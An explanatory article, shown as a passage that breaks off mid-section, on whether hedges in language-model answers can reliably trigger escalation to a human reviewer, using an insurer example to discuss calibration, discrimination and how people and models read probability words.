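# Whether hedging by language models is a reliable trigger for escalating to a human

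## What escalating on hedged wording means

Organisations now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer customers, screen documents and draft decisions. Many of those that cannot check every answer escalate some cases, which means passing them to a human instead of acting on the model's answer. Escalation is also called "deferral" in the research literature. One simple way to choose these cases is to look at how the model words its answer. A hedge, also called an "epistemic marker", is a word or phrase that marks a statement as less than certain, such as "probably" or "I think". A hedge trigger is a rule that escalates an answer when its wording expresses doubt. The rule is appealing largely because it needs nothing but the text of the answer, but it helps only if models hedge more on the answers they get wrong than on those they get right.

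Some systems already use rules like this. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (Rahgozar and Mortezaagha, 2026) describes one for screening medical abstracts. A pattern search checks the model's written reasons for any of ten expressions, including "might", "unclear", "not sure", "possibly" and "hard to say". A match, or a self-reported confidence below "high", sends the abstract to a second pass. That pass uses the same model with extra information, whereas an office would send the case to a person, but the trigger is the same. Salesforce advertises that companies can configure its Agentforce product to acknowledge gaps in its knowledge and to hand, for example, a question about tax on retirement savings to a human adviser.

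### Two answers at an insurer

Suppose a car insurer runs an assistant like "Eva", the example built for the fictional Acme Insurance in Anthropic's developer guide *Customer support agent*. Acme's electric-car policies cover home charging equipment. Rental car reimbursement is an optional extra. Suppose the insurer also holds back every answer that contains a hedge and puts it in a clerk's queue.

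Suppose an insurer uses a model to draft replies to customers, and a program sends any draft that contains a hedge to a clerk. One customer asks about a home charger damaged in a storm, and the model drafts "Your policy probably covers the charger." The program finds "probably", and the clerk checks the policy, confirms the cover and sends a plain yes twenty minutes later. Another customer asks who pays for a rental while their car is in the workshop, and the model drafts "Your policy pays for a rental car during repairs." This draft contains no hedge, so it goes to the customer unchecked. But the customer never bought rental cover, and nine days later someone has to pay the rental bill.

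The charger answer is a false alarm, because it was right but went to a human. The rental answer is a missed error, because it was wrong and did not. Both examples make the rule look bad. If their wordings were swapped, the same rule would look excellent, since the clerk would catch the mistake and the customer with the charger would get an instant reply. The rule does not determine which of these results the insurer gets.

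### The chain from confidence to review

Escalating on hedged wording depends on a chain of steps. The model has some confidence in its answer and expresses it in words, a person or program reads those words, a rule determines whether to escalate, and a human reviews the answer if it is escalated.

Escalating on hedged wording depends first on the model being less confident, on the whole, when its answer is wrong. Researchers can't observe that confidence directly, so they estimate it from behaviour, usually by asking the same question many times and counting how often the same answer comes back. The count is called sampling agreement, and the confidence inferred from it is called the model's intrinsic confidence. If an insurer has loaded last year's policy terms into its assistant, the model may give the same wrong answer every time. Wording that accurately reflected the model's confidence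 would not reveal that error, because the model would have no doubt to express.

Next, the model's wording has to change with its confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that expressed confidence depends both on whether the model registers its own uncertainty and on whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately. The rental answer could have failed on either count. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) adds that the words can report an estimate produced by a separate method, or the model can estimate and report in one step. A hedge that a model volunteers is the second kind, so the insurer has no separate estimate to check it against.

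The reader, human or software, then has to pick out the wording that expresses doubt and ignore the rest. Word lists do this imprecisely. "Could be" is on Rahgozar and Mortezaagha's list, and it would catch "the form could be posted or emailed", which expresses no doubt. "Probably" is not on the list, so the list would have missed the charger answer. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, had people code the wording by hand on three levels, with "hedged" for phrases like "I think" and "might", "assertive" for words like "definitely", and "qualified" in between. "Likely" falls in the middle level, together with plain statements. Both methods are reasonable, but an answer beginning "I think" would count as hedged under the hand coding and not under the word list.

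After a system identifies the hedges in a reply, it needs a rule for when to escalate. The simplest rule escalates on any hedge, but this works poorly for long answers because a reply that makes six claims and attaches one "might" to a side issue goes to a human reviewer just like a reply that hedges its main point. How strict the rule should be depends on how much harm an uncaught error would do compared with the effort of a review.

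Last, the human has to be able to do better than the model. A clerk with the policy on screen can settle the charger question in a minute, but if the clerk sees only the draft, they can only approve it or guess, and escalating just delays the answer.

Later steps cannot recover an answer that an earlier step failed to escalate. The insurer's wrong rental answer never reaches the queue, so it goes out uncorrected no matter how good the clerk is.

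### What a hedge can mean

The scheme is based on the assumption that a hedge expresses doubt about the answer, which is often true. For example, a model that writes "I'm not sure whether your policy includes rental cover" lacks a fact that is on file. Escalating is justified in this case because a clerk can look the fact up.

"It will probably rain tomorrow" can be a complete and correct report of a forecast by someone who has no doubt what the forecast is. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) distinguishes "I am 90% sure" from "there is a 90% chance". The first phrase suits epistemic uncertainty, a gap in the speaker's knowledge, such as whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile. The second suits aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the world, such as whether a fair coin will land heads at least once in two flips. *Reliable and Responsible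 Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, notes that no further context or training would let a model improve on 50% for a single coin flip. A clerk couldn't improve on it either. So if the assistant writes "a second claim will probably raise your premium", and the insurer's figures show this, escalating helps only if someone has to decide whether to take the risk.

"Probably" can express uncertainty about things a person could find out or uncertainty due to chance. Ülkümen and colleagues also regard most real events as mixtures of the two. The result of a football match depends partly on things a person could find out, like the strength of the teams, and partly on luck. A word list can't be used to determine which kind of uncertainty the model's "probably" refers to.

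A model can also hedge because the question is ambiguous. Sadi and colleagues give the example "I'm not sure which team you're referring to", and they count a reply that only asks for the missing information as declining to answer. The phrase "not sure" would match most lists of hedging words, but a reviewer who knows no more than the model about which team the user meant can't resolve the ambiguity, so the person to ask is the user. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) similarly pairs ambiguous requests with clarification, and missing facts with looking them up or deferring to someone else. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense instead pair ambiguity with not answering, which seems less suited to a service desk, where the customer can still reply.

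Even when a staff member has to clear up an ambiguity, the case may not need a full review. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared by people and AI agents, describes a customer with two active orders who mentions cancelling only one. The agent sends a short question with fixed options, uses a default if no reply comes in time, and then finishes the job.

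People also hedge to be polite, and they do it more with someone of higher status, such as a manager or a teacher, as Ulmer and colleagues recount from the linguistics literature. They hedge when the consequences are serious, and to limit the blame if they turn out wrong. Human text gives a model many such hedges to copy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) contains a scoring guide that awards up to four points for hedging, because a softened claim lowers the other person's urge to argue. Its examples include "my understanding is" but also "often", "largely" and "most". The last three usually limit a claim's scope, as in "Most policies exclude racing", which is a firm statement about most policies.

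The same guide gives no credit for filler that puts no real limit on certainty. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) describes something similar called "performed hesitancy", which is wording that sounds uncertain without expressing real uncertainty, unlike markers that tie a claim to some evidence. "Insurance can be complicated, and every situation is different" would be an example. If the assistant opens every coverage answer with that sentence, and the rule counts it as a hedge, the clerk receives every coverage answer.

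A hedge trigger reduces all of these meanings to one yes or no. Lin and colleagues make the same objection to numerical confidence scores, arguing that a single number that combines ambiguity with ignorance is not enough to determine the right response. A rule that checks only whether a hedge is present provides even less information, though a person who reads the whole sentence can often tell the meanings apart.

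### Cases that need a human at any confidence

Some cases should also go to a person however sure the model is. If a customer asks to cancel a car insurance policy, the model may understand the request perfectly and have no reason to hedge, but cancelling would leave the driver uninsured. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names two main triggers for human intervention. The first is that the agent has failed too many times, for instance by not understanding what a customer wants after several attempts. The second is that the action is sensitive, irreversible or high in stakes, such as cancelling an order, authorising a large refund or making a payment. Neither trigger depends on the model's wording. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise uses an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity to determine when a human should decide.

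The same is true of missing authority. Anthropic's instructions for Eva forbid the assistant from making unauthorised promises or agreements, and a model can be right that a goodwill payment would be fair yet lack the authority to offer one. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, an agent that declines to act gives a category for doing so, and "insufficient evidence" and "authority boundary" are separate categories.

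*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent escalate if any one of three conditions holds: the probability of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. An irreversible action therefore goes to a human even at a 99% chance of success. Hedged wording could at most stand in for the probability in the first condition, and the other two need rules of their own.

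### Calibration and discrimination

When doubt is the right reason to escalate, the quality of the signal depends on two properties that people often confuse. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. With perfect calibration, answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its scale.

Take ten answers from the insurance assistant, seven right and three wrong, and three signals that might accompany them.

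| Signal | Seven right answers | Three wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant score | 70% each | 70% each | 0 | 0.5 |
| Inflated score | 99% each | 90% each | 0.28 | 1 |
| Hedged wording | one hedged | two hedged | undefined | 0.76 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the answers at 70% are right, but it is useless for choosing which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use the same 70% example to point out that a calibrated model's scores may not show which individual answers are right. The inflated score is poorly calibrated because it gives 90% to answers that are all wrong, yet it scores every wrong answer below every right one. A rule that escalates anything under 95% would therefore send the clerk only the three errors.

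Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. To calculate it, the analyst groups answers by confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A lower ECE means better calibration. For the inflated score, the gap is 1 percentage point on seven answers and 90 on three, so the ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90, or about 0.28. The result depends somewhat on how the analyst groups the answers.

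AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the signal has only two values, hedged or not, AUROC is one plus the share of wrong answers that are hedged minus the share of right answers that are hedged, all divided by two. Here that is (1 + 2/3 − 1/7) / 2, or about 0.76. A model that hedges equally often on right and wrong answers scores 0.5, no matter how often it hedges.

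Three of the ten answers are hedged and go to the clerk, so coverage, the share of cases the model handles without escalation, is 70%. One of the three is right, which makes it a false alarm. One of the seven answers that go directly to customers is wrong. This is a missed error, and it puts the error rate among those seven at 14%, compared with 30% if there were no trigger. A trigger has to do better than sending three randomly chosen answers to the clerk, which would leave the error rate at 30% on average.

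The miss rate depends on the denominator. The single missed error is a third of all the errors but a seventh of the answers that went out. Either figure should be reported with coverage, the share of answers sent without escalation, because a trigger that escalates everything misses no errors but leaves all the work to the clerk. Anthropic suggests two separate targets for a support assistant, which are to handle typically 70 to 80% of enquiries without a human and to reach at least 95% accuracy in escalating the conversations that need one.

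### Why discrimination comes first

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful for deployment than calibration. That is reasonable when a person reads "80% sure" and has to decide how much to rely on it, but ranking matters more for a yes-or-no trigger. The trigger depends only on whether a score is above or below the threshold, so inflated scores do no harm as long as the threshold is raised to match, as it was when the insurer set it at 95%. The constant score is useless at any threshold, because the insurer can only send all ten answers to the clerk or none of them.

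Hedged wording has no calibration until someone decides what number "probably" stands for. The insurer needs to know how often hedged and unhedged answers are wrong, and it can estimate both rates by checking a sample of each. In the ten-answer example, the rates are two in three for hedged answers and one in seven for unhedged ones. If the rates were equal, the clerk would catch as many errors on average by picking the same number of answers at random.

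Hedges are also harder to adjust as a trigger than a numerical signal, such as a percentage the model states or the probability it assigns to its own text. With a number, the insurer can move the threshold, accepting more reviews for fewer missed errors or the reverse. A simple hedged-or-not rule has only one setting. The insurer can lengthen or shorten the list of hedging words, or grade them from weak to strong, but the model's phrasing habits still largely determine the trade-off.

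## What probability words mean to people and to models

A hedge trigger works only if the writer and the reader of a word like "probably" take it to mean roughly the same thing. Readers can easily misjudge what the writer meant, as happened in March 1951, when the CIA's Office of National Estimates called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked what odds the phrase stood for. Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman and his staff had thought it meant much lower odds.

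In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recounts asking each of the other board members what odds they had had in mind. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. They had worked on the sentence together and believed they agreed because they had all accepted the same words.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, then tried to tie phrases to numbers. They first gave each of eleven phrases its own odds, but dropped the scheme because their evidence was too inexact for such fine distinctions and readers would have missed them anyway. Their second attempt started from the numbers and used five levels.

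| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

The steps don't quite meet. A chance of 15% has no phrase at all.

Kent kept "possible" off this scale. He wanted to reserve it for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the analyst cannot estimate, and he listed "could", "may", "might" and "perhaps" as equivalents. Hedge triggers tend to search for these same words, and the medical screening list described earlier includes both "might" and "possibly". On Kent's definition, a match would mean that the writer cannot estimate the odds, which is arguably a better reason to ask a human than a low estimate would be. But Kent also knew that many people use "possible" for low odds, below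 40, 30 or 20%, and a program that finds the word cannot distinguish the two uses.

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the scheme gave language a bogus precision. He dropped the idea of an agreed vocabulary but was still arguing for consistent usage almost fourteen years later.

### Groups agree better than individuals do

Later research suggests that Kent's board was fairly typical, although average readings are more orderly than his story implies. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, whose participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly from group to group. They also followed a simple rule that adding "very" halves the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" is 70%,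 "very likely" should be about 85%.

That rule holds up well in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021), a review of 33 studies of how laypeople understand health information. The pooled averages were 72% for "likely" and 84% for "very likely". But individual answers varied much more than the averages. For "probable", group averages ranged only from 66% to 74%, while individual answers ranged from 20% to 100%. For "common", even the averages differed widely, with 34% in one sample and 71% in another, and individual answers ranged from 10% to 100%.

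In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely Sonia thought rain was, in steps of five points. Across 14 expressions, two people picked at random gave the same answer 18% of the time on average. Someone who always gave the most popular answer would have matched another person 28% of the time. Most of the mismatches were not huge, but a difference of five points can change the result of a rule with a precise cut-off.

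Disagreement among people is a different problem from inconsistency within one person. If one clerk always takes "probably" to mean 60% and another always takes it to mean 80%, both are consistent, and the insurer could allow for the difference. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes*, summarise older work in which people's readings stayed fairly stable over time and the terms fell into a consistent order. But Belem and colleagues cite studies that found high variability within individuals as well. The safest conclusion is that readings vary less within one person than between people, at least while the context stays the same.

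People largely agree on the order of probability words even when they assign them different numbers. Kong, Barnett and Mosteller, in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, compared their results for seven expressions with those of an earlier study and found the same order but different numbers. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, by Kucharski, describes a much larger online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave percentages for phrases and judged which of two phrases meant the higher probability. Nobody put "almost no chance" above "will happen", but people agreed less about phrases in the middle of the scale and split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" was likelier. According to Kucharski's methods page, *CAPphrase*, people gave percentages for 19 phrases and each compared ten pairs, one of them a repeat to check consistency.

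Andreadis and colleagues are more pessimistic about order. They see no assurance that patients will think a "common" outcome is likelier than a "rare" one, because some people put "rare" as high as 80% and others put "common" as low as 10%. This is a fair warning about patients who each see one word, but it is weaker evidence that any one person would rank "rare" above "common", since the two extreme answers may have come from different people. Someone who puts "rare" at 80% may have misread the question, or may put "common" higher still.

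"Possible" is the least consistently understood of these words. Mosteller and Youtz singled it out because it meant different things to different people, and Ulmer and colleagues report a range from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Many readers put it near zero and many others near 50%, so the average describes neither group well.

### What surrounds the word

People also interpret a probability word differently depending on the event it describes. One influence is the base rate, or how often that kind of event happens. Ulmer and colleagues describe experiments in which people assigned the same phrase a higher probability when it referred to a frequent event than when it referred to a rare one. So a customer might take "your claim will possibly be delayed" to mean a larger chance than "your car will possibly be stolen", even if the writer meant the same probability in both cases.

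Studies differ on how an event's severity affects the way people read probability words. In one experiment that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people read "possible" as more likely for deafness than for insomnia, though the two conditions were described as equally prevalent. Andreadis and colleagues found slightly lower readings for severe events: 10% for a "rare" severe event against 14% for a "rare" mild one, and 43% against 50% for "common". Base rates probably explain the difference. Severe side effects are usually less frequent than mild ones, and a reader who knows this will give a lower number unless the experimenter holds frequency constant. The effect in the health review was also small compared with the variation among individuals.

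Training does not remove these influences. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities* that weather forecasters who have learned to tie certain numbers to certain phrases interpret those phrases just as variably as other people do when the context changes. They also cite studies of climate reports in which people's interpretations varied with their ideology and beliefs about climate change. In their own experiment, which used statements from intelligence reports, they found no link between people's politics and their best estimates.

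People agree less about the meaning of negative probability words than positive ones. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of people's best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz also found, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, that positive expressions are mostly closer to 50% than their negative counterparts. In the pooled health data, "likely" is 22 points above 50% and "unlikely" is 32 points below it.

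Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *What is a “likely” amount?*, found that when people describe amounts, they call the most typical value "likely" even when its probability is low. An assistant that writes "the repair will likely cost £1,200" may mean only that £1,200 is more typical than £900 or £2,000. The chance of a bill of exactly £1,200 could be tiny, and a trigger that converted "likely" to 72% would then greatly overestimate it.

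### How models read the same words

Some systems may use a language model to judge how doubtful another model's answer sounds. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested what numbers models attach to probability words. They asked 19 models to give each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", a whole number from 0 to 100, and repeated each request ten times. The models ranged from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The human figures for comparison came from Mosteller and Youtz.

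The models ranked the words in the same order as people and placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly where people do. They tended to give the other words higher numbers than people did. The largest difference was again for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people, and the models disagreed with each other more on it than on any other word. The models' numbers were also higher for both words in pairs such as "likely" and "unlikely". People's averages for those two add up to only 85, while the models' add up to about 96, closer to the 100 expected of true opposites.

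A clerk may therefore misread a model even when it uses its words consistently. If the model writes "it is unlikely that the storm damaged the wiring", "unlikely" means a somewhat higher probability than the clerk will assume. The difference is modest for most words, and smaller than the difference between two clerks' interpretations.

Earlier work looks less favourable to the models. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4's numbers differed from people's on 12 of 17 expressions, with a gap of 15 points between the medians for "likely". Yet Belem and colleagues tested ten models of the same period and found that seven matched the human crowd better than a typical individual did. Both results can hold because a model that gives nearly the same number every time can be close to the centre of human opinion and still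 differ measurably from a crowd whose answers spread widely. Tang and colleagues also found that GPT-4's median for one phrase, "we doubt", moved by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts, which is a reason to check an English table of hedges before using it in another language.

Petridis and colleagues also tested models on converting numbers to words and back. They gave a model a number, such as 83, and asked for the word or short phrase that best described it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If the model described 83 as "very likely" and then converted "very likely" to 90, the error was 7 points. They did this 150 times per model. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of about 25.

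| Reader | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| *Always answering 50* | *25* |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

Some error is unavoidable because a handful of phrases cannot cover a hundred numbers, but this accounts for less than two of GPT-5.5's 4.5 points of error. The large models clearly have a usable scale, and several of the smallest do not. Size is not a perfect guide, though, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than the larger Opus. Small models are the cheap way to read every outgoing message, so an operator who plans to use one should first run this test on it, which takes a few hundred short queries.

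The models' choice of words also varied. Given the same number five times, GPT-5.4 nearly always used the same phrase, while Gemma 4 8B used about three different ones. The experimenter supplied the number in all these tests, so they don't measure whether a model's words match its own confidence when it answers a real question.

In the same study, asking models to explain their readings generally made each model more consistent but increased the differences between models. It also caused some odd failures. GPT-5.4 nano at one point reversed the scale and estimated a 90% chance for "impossible". Another model, gpt-oss-20b, began judging how probable the text of the prompt was, and gave "almost certain" a 1.

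### When the reading model has a view of its own

Belem and colleagues chose the sentences about Sonia and the rain so that readers could have no opinion on the facts. They then repeated the test with statements about common knowledge, half of them true and half false. The task was still to report what the speaker believed, so whether a statement was true should have made no difference.

Whether the statement was true affected people's answers somewhat and models' answers considerably more. Across the six models that had agreed best with people, the average number was 7 points lower when the statement was false. For "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. A check with 400 further statements found gaps between about 6 and 17 points in all but one model. The models' ratings of the speaker's confidence were apparently affected by their own estimates of whether the claim was true. These models date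 from 2024. Petridis and colleagues tested newer ones, but only on each word without a statement attached, so their results do not show whether the problem has shrunk.

Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines to two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists found something "probable". For the claim that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. For a claim that early vaccination increases the chances of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". Most readers will prefer those headlines to faithful ones. But if the insurer uses a second model to shorten drafts before a clerk reads them or software scans them against a word list, and that model treats a doubtful claim as true, it may remove the hedge that would have triggered escalation.

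This bias can help or harm escalation, depending on which policy terms the second model has. If it has the correct terms and the first model does not, it will tend to read the wrong answer as less certain, which makes the answer more likely to go to a clerk. If both have last year's terms, the second model will read the hedge on the wrong answer as milder than it was, which makes escalation less likely. An insurer that wants a second opinion would do better to ask for one openly and keep it separate from the reading of hedges. Otherwise it cannot tell whether the result reflects the first model's hedge or the second model's view of the answer. A plain word list avoids this problem because it does not assess what the answer says about rental cover.

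### From a word to a threshold

Suppose the insurer's manager now sets a rule that the program must escalate any answer with less than a 70% chance of being right. The program has only the draft, which says the charger is "likely" covered, so it needs a number for "likely". The figure from the pooled health studies is 72%, so the program would send the answer out. It would do the same using Kent's figure of 75% for "probable", which Kent lists as a synonym for "likely". The US intelligence standard defines "likely" as 55 to 80%. Using the midpoint of that range, 67.5%, the program would send this answer and every other answer containing "likely" to the clerk.

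The manager meant to set a tolerance for error, but the result depends on the choice of table. Having people interpret the words would not fix the rule either. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, best estimates for "likely" averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. If those estimates followed a bell curve, about four readers in ten would put the word below 70% and escalate the draft, while the other six would not. More than half the percentages in Kucharski's quiz were multiples of 10, so many readers would choose exactly 70%, and "below 70%" and "70% or below" could produce quite different queues.

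Moving the threshold gives coarse control, because it changes which answers are escalated only when it passes the value assigned to a word. If "likely" counts as 72% and "very likely" as 84%, raising the threshold from 75% to 80% has no effect on answers that use either word.

A coarser rule avoids most of this because it uses only the order of the words, so no one has to decide whether "probably" means 65% or 75%. The insurer could send answers with "might" or "possibly" to the clerk first, then those with "probably" or "likely" if the clerk has time, and let those with "almost certainly" go out without review. AUROC, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, also depends only on order, so two tables that rank the words identically give the same result even if every number differs. The groups should be broad enough to keep words like "could" and "might" together, since people don't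 agree on which means a higher probability.

Even a coarse rule has to account for what the probability word describes. "Your policy is very unlikely to cover racing" contains a low-probability phrase, but it is a confident no. A program that ranks phrases from low to high would put this reply at the head of the clerk's queue. The insurer needs to rank replies by confidence in the answer, which for a yes-or-no question depends on how far the probability is from 50%. If "unlikely" means 18%, a customer who is told that racing is unlikely to be covered has received a no with 82% confidence, which is firmer than a "likely" yes. Phrases in the middle of the scale, like "an even chance", express the most doubt.

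"Possible" is somewhat hard to rank among probability words, since some readers place it near zero and others near the middle. This may matter little for escalation. A customer can't rely on "the charger is possibly covered" whether it means 10% or 50%, so the clerk should probably see that answer.

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well a human scale carries over to models' answers. They compiled human values for 115 expressions, using an average of 336 ratings per expression. They then gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 the list of expressions, prompted them to express their uncertainty in words, and scored the answers with the human values. If an answer contained several expressions, they averaged the values, as people tend to do. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the scores separated right from wrong answers better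 than chance. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, they did worse than chance because wrong answers tended to have more confident wording. Assigning different numbers to the expressions would not have fixed this unless it also changed their order.

Duan and colleagues drop the values that people assign to probability words and fit new ones for each model, using answers already marked right or wrong. In effect, "likely" comes to mean however often the model is right when it writes "likely". This suits escalation better than any survey of human readers, because the insurer cares about the error rate of answers that use the word. A phrase that has occurred only twice gives almost no evidence about its error rate, so the method pulls phrases of similar meaning towards similar values. The estimate for "virtually certain" can then draw on data from more common phrases. An insurer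 with a few hundred checked drafts could use a cruder method and pool the words into three or four groups.

### What fixed vocabularies and bracketed numbers repair

Several institutions have adopted official definitions of probability words, which Kent was unable to do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, defines "very likely" as over 90%. The European Commission has definitions for drug labels, and American and British intelligence each have their own. These definitions settle what writers are supposed to mean, but they have had much less effect on how readers interpret the words.

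The largest test used sentences from IPCC reports. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes this survey, which Budescu and colleagues published in 2014, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. People read eight sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave the probability they thought the authors intended, with a lower and an upper bound. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions were. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the study covered 24 countries and that the vast majority of respondents took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

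| Word | Official definition | Typical reading | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% (IPCC) | Around 70% | Fordham University |
| Likely | 55–80% (US intelligence) | 75% | Wintle and colleagues |
| Common | 1–10% (EU drug labels) | 59% | Andreadis and colleagues |
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% (EU drug labels) | 10% | Andreadis and colleagues |

When a definition departs from ordinary usage, readers can badly misunderstand it. A patient who reads "rare" on a drug label as 10% overestimates the risk at least a hundredfold. British intelligence defines "realistic possibility" as a 40 to 50% chance, but people's answers for it varied more than for any other phrase in Kucharski's quiz. It also closely resembles the phrase that caused confusion on Kent's board.

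One remedy is to base the definitions on what people already mean by the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) did this for the IPCC's terms in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. In one version of their method, the boundary between "likely" and "very likely" is the number that equally many people associate with each. Budescu reports that about 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations agreed with such ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. More than half still fell outside the new ranges, and no single set of ranges can match people who disagree with one another.

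Printing the range beside the word works better. Wintle and colleagues had 924 people, mostly Australians, read eight statements from US intelligence reports. Some saw only the words. Others could click a link to the table of definitions, or hover over the word to see its range. The last group saw the range printed in the text, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Each person gave the lowest and highest probability they thought the writer meant, and the researchers measured how far that range overlapped the official one. For example, an answer of 1 to 15% and the official 5 to 20% share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

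Average overlap was 32% with words alone, 39% with the link, 40% with the hover text and 66% with brackets. The link and the hover text did poorly largely because people ignored them. Fewer than half used either one even once, despite instructions. Wintle and colleagues report that people in Budescu's survey opened the linked table about one time in eight. For an escalation queue, this suggests that a style guide defining "probably" will go mostly unread by clerks, so the draft itself has to include the range. Even in the bracket group, 18% of the best estimates fell outside a range printed in the same sentence.

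Writers who resist putting numbers on their probability words may come to accept them. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers beside its probability phrases from 2004 to 2011. Staff objected at first, partly because percentages might look like the result of a calculation, but they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their own judgements. Readers also seem to want numbers. In 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues examined, most people preferred numbers, either alone or alongside words.

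When the reader is a program, a fixed vocabulary ensures that "likely" is read the same way every time. The program looks up the word's number in a table, so politics, fatigue and personal scales don't affect the reading as they can with people. But the table settles only how the word is read, not why the model wrote it. If the insurer adds "(55–80%)" after every "likely" in the drafts, the clerk will know what the company means by the word and may reasonably assume that someone has estimated the chance, when the model may have written "likely" because insurance letters usually do.

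The insurer could instead instruct the model to supply its own figure, so that a draft reads "likely (70%)". The program could then compare the 70 with the threshold and ignore the word. That avoids every difficulty this section describes in turning words into numbers, although Ulmer and colleagues caution that a figure like 65% is often a rounded guess that looks more exact than it is. Escalation would then depend on the model's stated confidence instead of its hedging, and would be only as reliable as the numbers the model supplies.

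## Whether a model's hedges track its own confidence

"Perhaps" could still work as a trigger even if a model used it quite differently from people. If the model wrote "perhaps" only when about 60% confident and "I think" only when about 90% confident, the insurer could use values fitted to the model, as Duan and colleagues did. This works only if the model uses each phrase at roughly the same confidence every time.

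In most models that researchers have tested, hedges track the model's own confidence fairly well on one kind of question but much less well when the kind of question changes. Whether a model hedges at all is a steadier sign of its confidence than which hedge it uses.

### Measuring intrinsic confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, set out a way of measuring intrinsic confidence that later studies have largely kept. They take the model's answer to a question, sample 20 more answers to the same question, and have a second model judge whether each one contradicts the original. Then

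confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ all sampled answers).

If the insurer's assistant answers that the policy covers the home charger, and 5 of 20 further answers contradict this, its intrinsic confidence is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. Answers are compared only on content. "1961", "I think he was born in 1961" and "August 4, 1961" all agree about a birth year, so a hedged repeat supports the answer as much as a plain one. This keeps the measure of confidence separate from the wording that researchers want to compare with it. Using a model to judge whether answers agree seems to add little error. On 100 examples, scores from the judge model correlated at 0.97 with scores from the researchers' own labels.

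Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, give each hedge a value by averaging this measure of intrinsic confidence over every sentence in which a model uses the hedge on a given task. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this for "I think" on two kinds of insurance question.

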